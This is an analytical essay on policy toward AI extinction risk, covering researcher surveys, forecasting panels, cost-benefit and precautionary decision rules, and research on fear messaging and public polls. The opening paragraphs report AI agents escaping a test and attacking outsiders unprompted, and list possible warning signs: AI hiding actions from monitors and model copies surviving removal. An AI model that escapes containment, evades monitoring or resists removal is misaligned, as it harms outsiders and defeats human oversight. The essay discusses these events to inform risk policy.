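By their own definition, one risk is no longer speculative. AI agents can escape a test and attack outsiders without being told to, so the chance of this happening cannot be zero. Debate alone is no longer enough for incidents on that scale, and governments have good reason to plan for the next one. The breach did not show whether such agents could defeat people determined to stop them, which they would have to do to cause extinction. The case for study without alarm still holds for the later steps of the scenario.

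The case for keeping to debate and research would be much stronger if its supporters said what finding would next persuade them that more was needed. Candidates include an AI hiding its actions from monitors looking for exactly those actions, copies of a model surviving a serious attempt to remove them, and a model designing and training a more capable successor without human help. Each of these could happen while people were still able to respond. A sceptic who insists on proof that a superintelligence can kill everyone would get it only when it was too late to act.

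## How to decide when the probability is unknown

A government that can't wait for proof can still use probabilities to decide what to do. For floods and road accidents, officials multiply the probability of the harm by its size and compare the result with the cost of preventing it. For AI-driven extinction, there are many estimates of the probability, but they range from almost zero to almost certain. Campaigners for public alarm tend to quote the high estimates, sceptics doubt that any of them means much, and planners hope to make decisions without them.

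### Surveys of AI researchers

Many of the quoted figures come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports predictions that 2,778 researchers made in October 2023. One question asked how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave much higher figures.

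AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The median estimate had doubled to 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. A quarter of the researchers said 1% or less, and another quarter said 25% or more. Hanania concludes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the field "can't agree on anything".

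Only about one in ten of the 19,874 people invited in 2024 replied, and they may be more or less worried than those who didn't. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because AI Impacts took its names from venues where those companies now publish less. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underrate the method because of misunderstandings.

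Small changes in wording can also change the answers a lot. The 2024 respondents gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave even odds by 2098, and AI Impacts can't fully explain the gap. The extinction question also covers permanent disempowerment, so a researcher who expects everyone to survive comfortably under machine rule could honestly answer 50%.

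The estimates don't settle what to do, either. When asked what pace of AI development would make them most optimistic, the same researchers split almost evenly, with 34% choosing a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced AI. Opinion may have changed since 2024, or the answers may differ because the questions did.

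Who is asked affects the estimate even more than how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the mean estimate among an audience at Harvard was 50.5% before the event began. The organisers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question, but people who choose to attend an event about extinction are also unlikely to think like everyone else.

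### Forecasting panels

Forecasters can offer a track record that others can check. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 people. Some were experts on AI, nuclear war or other dangers, and the rest were "superforecasters", who have predicted short-term events with unusual accuracy. They competed for prizes by making accurate forecasts and persuading one another. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that the two groups did not converge as the organisers had hoped. The median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

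The institute later scored both groups on 38 short-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the groups did equally well overall, so their records give no reason to prefer one group's figure to the other's.

In May and June 2026, just before the Hugging Face breach, the Forecasting Research Institute asked another panel how likely it is that AI will kill more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period by 2100. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Extinction must be less likely, since it would require everyone else to die too, but nobody knows how much less.

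The format of a question can greatly change the answer. In 2023 the institute asked people for the probability of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, and the median answer was 5%. When it asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X" and gave examples such as death by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, an online critic describes this as proof of how easily wording biases people. One of the institute's researchers replied that it is mainly a problem of measuring beliefs about very small probabilities. Either way, the figure a politician hears could differ by a factor of 750,000 depending on the question's format.

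Some people try to avoid such guesses by estimating how likely each step of a scenario is and multiplying the probabilities. Bates's *'Dissolving' AI Risk* estimates about a 1.6% probability of a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI. This method shows readers where the assumptions are, but it compounds their errors. If a scenario has five steps and the probability of each could be anywhere from 20% to 80%, the product could be anywhere from 0.03% to 33%.

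More discussion might not make the estimates converge. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast into separate premises. The guests disagreed about extinction mainly because their forecasts and beliefs about causes differed, and seldom because their values did. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, both regard extinction as unacceptable but disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Evidence could settle both questions, though perhaps only after governments have had to decide how to respond.

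### Figures from individuals

Individual estimates are hard to compare because they come with different conditions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives two examples. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50% but gave no timeframe. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. His figure is therefore a reason to regulate, but nobody can infer from it how likely extinction is if governments do so.

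Hinton has called such figures wild guesses, but he told the BBC in September 2026 that 10% within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano used words instead of a number, warning of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. His wording avoids false precision, but one official may take "meaningful" to mean 1% and another 40%.

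In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. Kauk thinks their answers probably echo published polls and other training data. People read those polls too, so they may agree on 10% partly because they have seen the number so often.

### Why Narayanan and Kapoor would ignore the numbers

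Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not act on any of these estimates. They describe three ways in which a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic, and argue that all three fail for AI:

1. **Counting past cases.** A car insurer can do this because there have been many accidents. The extinction of animals and the Industrial Revolution reveal nothing about whether people can build a superintelligence or keep control of it.
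2. **Calculating from a theory.** Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and know how frequency falls with size, so they can estimate how often a huge one will strike. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI.
3. **Relying on the forecaster's record.** A good record in predicting elections or wars doesn't show that someone can predict extinction.

They support the last point with a thought experiment. One forecaster knows the true probability of each event and reports it. Another also knows it but never reports less than 1%, and so exaggerates a one-in-a-million danger ten thousand times. Their scores would still be nearly identical, because few of the events they predict are that rare. If the second forecaster's minimum is ε, the number of forecasts needed to tell the two apart grows roughly as 1/ε⁴ under the logarithmic score, a common measure of accuracy. When ε is 0.01,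 that is about a hundred million forecasts. Under the Brier score, another common measure, the number grows roughly as 1/ε⁶, or about a trillion forecasts for the same ε.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasters tend to overestimate the risk of extinction. People often go into AI research because they believe that AI will change the world, and people who worry about extinction may be more inclined to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score also gives forecasters a reason to guess high when they are unsure, because it carries an infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to an event that then happens and almost no penalty for exaggerating a rare danger.

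They would let governments use forecasts of nearer events, such as changes in employment, but they don't think a government should restrict people's freedom because of a probability it can't explain.

### The replies

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, argues that everyone who discusses policy relies on some estimate, and that numbers make it easier to see what people mean. Hickman worked for Metaculus, a forecasting website, and cites its record on Ukraine. Its users put the chance of a Russian invasion before 2023 at 34% in mid-December 2021 and at about 70% on 11 February 2022, while some newspapers were still saying that it wouldn't happen. Russia invaded on 24 February. The forecasts were a success, but the forecasters had a long history of wars to draw on and could watch troops gather at the border.

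Hickman also imagines two people, one who puts the probability of extinction at 10% and one who puts it at one in a million. Both would worry more if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day. The sceptic, who gives such an attack a 1% chance, would then raise his estimate to one in a thousand. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of coming to believe in a one-in-a-thousand risk implies a risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times what the sceptic claims. The error supports Hickman's case, because nobody would have noticed it if the sceptic had merely called extinction "very unlikely".

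Aryeh Englander, a reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter AI Snake Oil, raised a different objection there. If nobody can estimate the risk, he asked, how can they be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk? They had put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom. That is a fair rule for a liberal state, but it determines only who must give reasons, not how large the danger is. Their argument is strong enough to stop a minister from justifying a ban with an estimate of "10%", but it does not justify treating the risk as zero.

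Low forecasts are also a poor argument against regulation because, as one of Hanania's readers pointed out, some optimists may expect governments to restrict AI in time. Using their estimates to argue that restrictions are unnecessary would be like cancelling a vaccination campaign because doctors, expecting it to go ahead, predict few cases.

### A worked example

Suppose a plan costs $10 billion and removes one hundredth of the extinction risk, whatever that risk is. About 8.2 billion people are alive. If the risk is 10%, the plan lowers it by a tenth of a percentage point and saves 8.2 million lives on average, at about $1,220 each. The table gives the cost per life for lower risks, and for a measure that costs $1 trillion and has the same effect.

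| Extinction risk | Cost per expected life saved, $10 billion plan | Cost per expected life saved, $1 trillion measure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1,220 | $122,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1.2 million | $122 million |
| 1 in a million | $122 million | $12.2 billion |

Regulators routinely compare such costs with the value they place on a life, which they infer from what people will pay to reduce small risks to themselves. The US Department of Transportation valued a life at about $13 million in 2023. By that standard, the $10 billion plan is well worth its cost at the first two levels of risk and far too expensive at the third. It breaks even at a risk of about 1 in 107,000, and the $1 trillion measure breaks even at about 1 in 1,070.

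The tournament's AI experts and superforecasters could therefore agree on either measure. Even at the superforecasters' 0.38%, the $1 trillion measure would cost only about $3.2 million per expected life saved. Much of the disagreement over whether p(doom) is 1% or 10% makes no difference to this calculation.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the measure would remove one hundredth of the risk. That fraction is as unmeasured as the risk itself, since nobody knows how much a shutdown drill or a year's delay would reduce the chance of extinction. If the $1 trillion measure removed only a hundred-thousandth of the risk, it would cost about $400 million per expected life saved, even at the AI experts' estimate of 3%. A measure that gave people false confidence might increase the risk.

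Experts have at least guessed at the effect of precautions. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 study, 272 experts rated 24 dangers. If nothing changed, they gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. With practical precautions, they put only five above 10%. The drop from 18 to five may overstate the benefit, because it would include a danger that fell only from 11% to 9%. These catastrophes are also much smaller than extinction.

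It is also unclear what baseline a precaution should be compared with. Astronomers can calculate what an asteroid will do if nobody intervenes, but nobody can describe a world in which people take no precautions with AI. Companies try to make their systems controllable anyway, because customers want products that follow instructions. A reader raised this point in reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, and it affects every claim to have removed a given share of the risk.

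### Pascal's mugging

The calculation above counts only people who are alive today. Some philosophers would add everyone who might be born if humanity survives, which seems to justify almost any expense. If there could be 100 trillion such people and the extinction risk were only one in a billion, the $10 billion plan would still save 1,000 lives on average, at $10 million each, which is within the regulators' limit. The result depends on the assumed number of future people, and raising it to ten quadrillion cuts the cost to $100,000 per life.

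Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007, and Nick Bostrom later turned it into a short dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back much more than it contains. Pascal doesn't believe him, but the mugger can promise any amount, so he keeps raising the offer until even a tiny chance that he is honest gives handing over the wallet a higher expected value than keeping it.

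The same trick works against the plan. There may be a one-in-a-billion chance that the plan delays an invention that would have saved humanity from something else, and then the 100 trillion people count against it. Nobody can measure either chance, so the answer depends on which scenario someone thought of first.

One solution is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. The choice of threshold is arbitrary, but people ignore tiny risks whenever they cross a road. A threshold wouldn't dismiss AI risk as a whole because, as Huw Price noted, the claimed odds are far from tiny. But the chance that a particular measure will work may still be tiny. If extinction has a 10% chance and a campaign has a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing it, the campaigner is still relying on the mugger's argument. Without a threshold, expected value favours the response with the largest claimed benefits, which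 is usually public alarm.

### Sunstein's precautionary principle

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, thinks the strongest versions of the precautionary principle are incoherent. Precautions have their own risks, so a rule against taking any serious risk forbids every option, including doing nothing. Jonas's rule has the same problem when both having AI and going without it might end in extinction.

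In 2007 Sunstein proposed a narrower rule for catastrophic harm. Its modest form requires officials to take account of the expected harm from a catastrophe even if it is very unlikely and hard to picture. A more demanding form adds a margin of safety, much as homeowners pay more for fire insurance than they would lose to fire on average. Where nobody can assign probabilities, Sunstein would sometimes use "maximin", which means choosing the option whose worst result is least bad. He limits this by requiring officials to consider what the precaution costs and what dangers it creates.

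This rule clearly supports contingency planning, since the worst result of an unnecessary drill is some wasted money. It could also support a slowdown of a year or two. A permanent worldwide ban is harder to justify, because its worst results might include a lasting tyranny or a pandemic that nobody could stop. Officials can apply the rule without frightening anyone, so it does little to justify public alarm.

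### Posner's bounds

In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), the federal judge Richard Posner applied cost-benefit analysis without a known probability by working backwards from a decision to the probability it implies. Officials who refuse the $10 billion plan, but accept its assumed effect and the $13 million value of a life, are acting as if the risk were below 1 in 107,000. They may be right, but others can now ask them to justify that estimate.

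The answer depends on the monetary value assigned to human extinction. At $13 million per life, the loss of everyone on Earth comes to about $107 quadrillion, roughly a thousand times the world's annual output. Posner used a much lower figure of $600 trillion, at which the plan is worth its cost only if the risk is at least 1 in 600. The superforecasters' estimate just meets that threshold.

Posner wanted officials to use such calculations to find a range for the budget, not the perfect figure. The range would start with spending that is worthwhile even on cautious assumptions and stop before spending becomes wasteful even on generous ones. This approach favours funding research and inexpensive plans now, and postponing the most expensive measures until the range narrows. The result can still be wrong if officials misjudge what a plan would achieve.

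### Steps that work in many futures

Analysts at RAND and elsewhere have developed another approach for deep uncertainty, when experts can't agree on the probabilities or even on the model that would produce them. They test each option in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, without asking which is most likely, and find those in which it fails badly. They then look for an option that does reasonably well in nearly all the futures.

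Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Hickman asked, reasonably, what range they meant. Englander wanted the policies to help if the risk is high, too. Backup power for hospitals would help somewhat in both cases, but it wouldn't save anyone from a superintelligence determined to kill them. A government that adopts only measures useful in every future could still be unable to prevent extinction in the worst one.

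Ordinary risk managers face a version of this problem. Their four standard choices, according to Sætra and Danaher (2023) in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, are to tolerate a risk, treat it, transfer it to someone else or terminate the activity that causes it. Society can't transfer the risk of extinction to anyone. The other three choices roughly match further study, contingency planning and the ban that many alarmed campaigners want. Sætra and Danaher would make the response proportionate to the risk, and they tentatively rate runaway AI as unlikely but very harmful. Because that rating is another guess, proportionality helps officials consider extinction alongside discrimination and pollution but doesn't determine how much they should spend on it.

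Choosing steps that make sense whether the danger is large or small favours contingency planning and the ordinary resilience measures that many sceptics already support. Public alarm does badly by this standard because it loses public trust if the danger turns out to be small.

### Triggers agreed in advance

A government can postpone an expensive decision by specifying in advance what observation will trigger it. Nobody knows how fast water levels in the Thames Estuary will rise, so Britain's plan for protecting London from flooding ties major works, such as replacing the Thames Barrier, to measured changes in sea level and other indicators. People who disagree about the climate in 2100 can still agree to build once the sea reaches a certain level.

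Contingency plans for AI have the same advantage. Hickman's two people could decide now what the government would do after a blackout caused by AI, before either knows which of them the evidence will support.

Legal triggers need careful wording, as one of the Forecasting Research Institute's survey questions shows. The median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because both models were already on the market, and a legal trigger with the same wording would not have applied either.

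A trigger, like a level on a severity scale, is useful only if it requires someone to act. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a majority of the national security experts surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. Their estimates have reached their own limit, but no law specifies what must happen as a result.

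Under a trigger rule, the government researches and debates the danger until a chosen event occurs, then carries out its contingency plan. This is reasonable if a visible disaster is likely to come before one that causes extinction, as many forecasters expect. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage, and some panellists thought such events would lead to protective rules before anything much worse happened. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that the first clear sign of a hostile superintelligence may come too late for anyone to respond. Gauges in the Thames give engineers years of notice, but nobody knows how much notice there would be of an AI disaster, so even people who agree on a trigger must still judge whether it is safe to wait for it.

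## What frightening messages do to people

Campaigners for public alarm expect frightening messages to change what people believe and then what they do. Critics expect the messages to distract people from present harms, or to make them miserable without achieving anything. Researchers have tested parts of each claim in experiments on messages about AI and in a much larger body of work on disease, nuclear war and climate change.

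### Extinction headlines and present harms

The largest experiments on AI test the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from harm AI is already doing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, run in February, May and June 2024. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about present problems, such as bias and misinformation, or five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

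The extinction headlines modestly raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 points in June. They didn't consistently lower concern about present harms, which rose by 0.18 points in February and by a smaller amount, possibly by chance, in June. People rated present harms as more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read.

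In one contrary result from May, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and testing that many will produce a few apparent effects by chance. After they corrected for this, the drop just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051, against a threshold of 0.05). In June they tried again with 4,800 people and found no drop. Any such distraction effect is therefore probably small.

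Oddly, participants thought that existential risks, if they came about, would have roughly the same impact as present harms. Hardly anyone who compared the two directly would say that the end of humanity matters about as much as biased software. Günther Anders might have seen this as proof that people's feelings don't keep up with the size of a disaster. A more mundane explanation is that the scale stopped at ten and people had already given high scores to losing their jobs, which left little room to score extinction higher.

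### Attention in governments and foundations

An experiment on individuals can't settle how institutions divide their attention. Participants rated each danger separately, so they could score all of them highly without having to choose among them, as legislatures and foundations must. They also read a few headlines once, which is very different from living through months of coverage.

The evidence about institutions is less rigorous, but most of it also counts against the idea that warnings of extinction distract from present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI came in October 2023, after months of such warnings, and it dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. That August, the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. In 2021 it had given the group $570,000 over five years. But three of the four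 discussions of risk at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 concerned dangers related to extinction. The organisers said that other national and international bodies were better placed to deal with present harms. That is plausible, but they would probably have said the same if extinction had crowded those harms out.

Arvind Narayanan, who argued in 2023 that extinction was not an urgent priority, no longer thinks that warning about it distracts people from AI's present harms. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes his response to Hoes and Gilardi's paper: "I was wrong about the distraction argument". He had reached that view more than a year earlier. He also thought that groups lobbying governments had not drawn attention away from each other, because campaigners on AI safety and on AI ethics had often benefited from each other's work despite being unwilling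 to cooperate. This is one person's judgement, not a measurement, but it carries more weight coming from a critic of extinction warnings.

### An hour with Nate Soares

Readers may soon forget five headlines. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* examines the effect of a longer argument, presented one evening at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes about why he expects superintelligence to kill everyone. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, before the audience asked questions. About 180 people came, and 89 of them answered the same survey before and after.

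Their mean estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (61%) gave the same answer both times, while 33% gave a higher one and 7% a lower one. Those who had known least about the subject moved the most:

| Prior familiarity with the argument | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
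| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The people who knew a little left more worried and much more confident in their opinion, with confidence up 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares take the link between higher estimates and higher confidence as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. We would also expect this link when people hear a practised speaker before they hear his opponents. Judging by the experts' answers, the effect may weaken as people learn more, but only two experts changed their estimates.

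The study has other serious weaknesses, several of which its authors acknowledge. The audience had chosen to come, and 93% of those surveyed already agreed that preventing extinction should be a global priority. It had no control group and no later survey to see whether the change lasted. Some people may have felt they ought to report more worry after a talk like that. Soares also helped write the study of his own event. The study measured beliefs and confidence, so it cannot show whether anyone was frightened or did anything afterwards.

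### Fear and efficacy

Most research on whether fear changes behaviour concerns health. A fear appeal is a message meant to change what people do by showing them a threat, such as a photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet. *Appealing to Fear* (Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, 2015) combined results from 248 groups totalling more than 27,000 people. On average, fear appeals shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations in the recommended direction, so a typical person who saw the frightening message ended up further in that direction than about 61% of the comparison group.

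Frightening messages had a larger effect when they included an efficacy statement, which tells people that a recommended action works and that they can carry it out. The average shift was 0.43 standard deviations with such a statement and 0.21 without one. Fear also did more to prompt a single act, such as going for a medical test, than to change a habit. Tannenbaum and her colleagues found no conditions under which fear appeals backfired. Many psychologists had expected fear without efficacy to backfire, because people who feel threatened and helpless may protect themselves by denying the danger.

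This is encouraging for campaigners, but the comparison with health is limited because nobody can lower their own risk of extinction by acting alone. A smoker who quits lowers her own risk of cancer, whatever other smokers do. A citizen worried about extinction can write to a legislator or join a campaign, but the result depends almost entirely on other people. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), brought up the *Terminator* films and then said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". His biggest worry was losing his job to a self-driving truck.

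Research on climate change is a closer guide, because individuals can't solve that problem alone either. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and colleagues (2024) tested eleven kinds of message on more than 59,000 people in 63 countries. A gloomy account of what climate change will do increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media by about 12%, more than any other message. Participants could also help by searching screens full of digits for particular numbers. This was tedious work, and the more they did, the more trees the researchers paid to have planted. None of the eleven messages made people do more of it, and several made them do less.

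Fear seems to help spread a message but do little to motivate tedious work for the cause. The rapid spread of Jacob Coxon's post fits this pattern, but it reveals little about what people did next. Sharing may also make people feel they have already contributed. The experiment is limited because planting trees is a private chore, while campaigners mostly want people to press for laws.

### Why frightened people keep using chatbots

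An experiment with parents suggests that people can really believe AI threatens them and still use it every day, which some commentators doubt. The experiment, described in *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents’ educational decisions*, concerned children's learning, not extinction. Researchers told 482 parents that AI tools can erode skills and gave another 511 no such information. Both groups had started out thinking that AI was good for quantitative skills. Those who received the information came to believe, on average, that unrestricted use does harm in the long run.

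Their demand for the tools hardly changed, but their support for collective restrictions increased. This makes sense if a parent fears that her child will fall behind classmates who use AI, since she would then rather have a rule for everybody than give up the tools alone. Someone who fears extinction has even less reason to give up chatbots, because doing so would be inconvenient and make no noticeable difference to the danger. People's support for regulation is therefore a better test of whether their fear is sincere than their everyday use of AI.

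Campaigners might also get more action by talking about everyday concerns instead of extinction. *From catastrophic to concrete*, a paper by the Centre for Future Generations and two partner organisations, reports a test of messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise people, and extinction came last in every demographic group. The centre suggests several reasons, including that people avoid thinking about death and can't connect the scenario with their own lives. It wants campaigners to raise everyday concerns first, in the hope that voters will then demand broader rules for AI.

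That strategy may well draw more people to meetings, but it could produce the wrong laws. Voters who are worried about jobs may ask for retraining or a tax on automation, neither of which would stop an AI system from escaping its makers' control. Recruiting people with one concern in order to act on another also invites distrust. It would be more straightforward to support measures that serve both purposes, such as independent testing, and explain both reasons.

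### How many people think AI could destroy humanity

Most Americans tell pollsters that AI might destroy humanity, but the size of the majority varies with the question, and one poll found no majority. The best-known figure is the 63% who saw at least a moderate risk in an online poll of 2,064 adults, which Public First conducted for Politico on 13–15 September 2026, the week after Coxon resigned. *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (The Blaze, 2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that another 22% saw a very small risk or none.

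That headline goes beyond the poll, which measured how large people thought the risk was, not how frightened they were. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes the same result more accurately.

Other pollsters asked about similar fears in different words. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, asked about concern. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) covers a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken between 29 May and 3 June, before the Hugging Face breach. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a Yahoo News survey of 1,770 adults by YouGov from October 2025. Gizmodo's *70% of Trump Voters Think AI Threatens Humanity, Poll Finds* covers the oldest poll, by Reuters and Ipsos, from May 2023.

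| Poll | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, May 2023 | Whether AI could threaten civilisation | 61% said it could |
| Yahoo News/YouGov, October 2025 | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% said somewhat or very likely |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | How likely humanity is to go extinct because of AI | 27% said likely |
| Politico, September 2026 | How great the risk is that AI will destroy humanity | 63% said at least moderate |
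| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | How concerned they are that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% were somewhat or very concerned |

The differences between these figures are much more likely to come from the questions asked than from belief in extinction falling by half in the spring of 2026 and then more than doubling by September. "Go extinct" means that everyone dies, while "destroy humanity" can also suggest the collapse of civilisation. The samples also differed, since registered voters are not the same group as all adults.

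People can call a risk "moderate" without thinking it likely, and those with no firm opinion often choose a middle answer. If Politico had counted only those who saw a significant risk or near certainty, its headline figure would have been 37%. Quinnipiac's wording is even weaker, because someone who thinks extinction very unlikely can be somewhat concerned that future systems "could potentially" threaten it, just as people who fly can be concerned about plane crashes.

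Adding a condition to a survey question also raises the share of people who agree. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that half of Americans thought it very likely that such systems would do significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". A person who expects companies to use proper safeguards could still agree.

The choice of answers matters just as much when pollsters ask what should be done. In Politico's poll, 48% agreed that AI is "good enough" and that development should pause, while 31% wanted it to continue. Someone who fears extinction could choose the pause, but so could someone who is content with today's chatbots. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 47% preferred to slow down and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI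 harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Many people who choose a pause when the only alternative is carrying on would probably be satisfied with a slowdown.

When Quinnipiac asked people which danger worried them more, 52% said people using AI to harm humanity and 33% said AI agents doing harm on their own. A politician who cites the 73% as support for measures against rogue AI should mention this result too.

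### Whether the September warnings changed minds

The two poll figures that SmarterArticles cites, 53% in October 2025 and 63% a year later, can't show that the September warnings moved opinion, because different firms asked different questions. To test that claim, pollsters would need to have asked the same people, or at least the same question, shortly before and after Coxon's post.

Quinnipiac repeated one question from March, on whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September, 53% expected more harm, almost the same share as before. People may worry about extinction without changing what they expect from AI in their daily lives. Over a longer period, people do seem to have become more worried. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that 63% of registered voters were extremely or very worried about AI in December 2025, up seven points in two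 years, but the question was about AI in general.

Party loyalties may be starting to matter. In the 2023 poll, 70% of Donald Trump's voters thought AI threatened humanity, compared with 60% of Joe Biden's. In Politico's poll, Kamala Harris's voters were more worried than Trump's, by 70% to 60%. The questions differed again, but a reversal is plausible now that Trump calls the danger a hoax. If the trend continues, the same warning may raise concern in one party and resistance in the other. For now the gap is small, and 17% of each side considers humanity's destruction almost certain.

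Distrust of the AI companies hasn't led most people to dismiss the warnings. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders, but in Politico's poll only 26% thought those leaders were talking about extinction as a marketing stunt. People may find executives more believable when they admit to a danger in their own product than when they praise it.

### Belief without priority

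Very few people who expect AI to cause extinction treat AI as an important political issue. In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI likely, but only 6% of all voters named AI among their two most important issues. Since 25% thought extinction likely and didn't name AI, only about 2% thought it likely and did name AI, or roughly one in thirteen of those who expect extinction. Among the other voters, about one in eighteen named AI. These fractions are approximate because of rounding, but expecting extinction seems to make voters only slightly more likely to call AI a priority.

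Saying "likely" to a pollster takes a few seconds and may just express dislike of AI. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. He compares it with abortion, where polls before 2022 showed that Americans opposed ending the constitutional right but gave little sign of how badly the Supreme Court's decision to end it would hurt Republicans. His poll offers some support for this. Voters opposed banning automation in most industries but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, where AI has already had the most effect.

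Voters who do care may also have no obvious way to act on their concern, which would leave them facing a threat without what Tannenbaum calls efficacy. The October 2026 survey by the Associated Press and NORC, reported in the Los Angeles Times, found that few Americans thought either party better at handling AI, although 67% disapproved of Trump's performance on it. A voter can't easily punish one party over AI if the other seems no better.

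In the same survey, people's answers depended heavily on whether they had to choose between issues. When asked about one goal at a time, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but almost as many said the same about protecting workers, and most also gave high importance to the environment and the economy. People's priorities are clearer when they can name only two issues, because they can't call everything important.

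SmarterArticles also points out that AI was missing from Gallup's March 2026 survey of national worries, in which 61% worried a great deal about health care. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Gallup asked about a list of 16 worries that didn't include AI.

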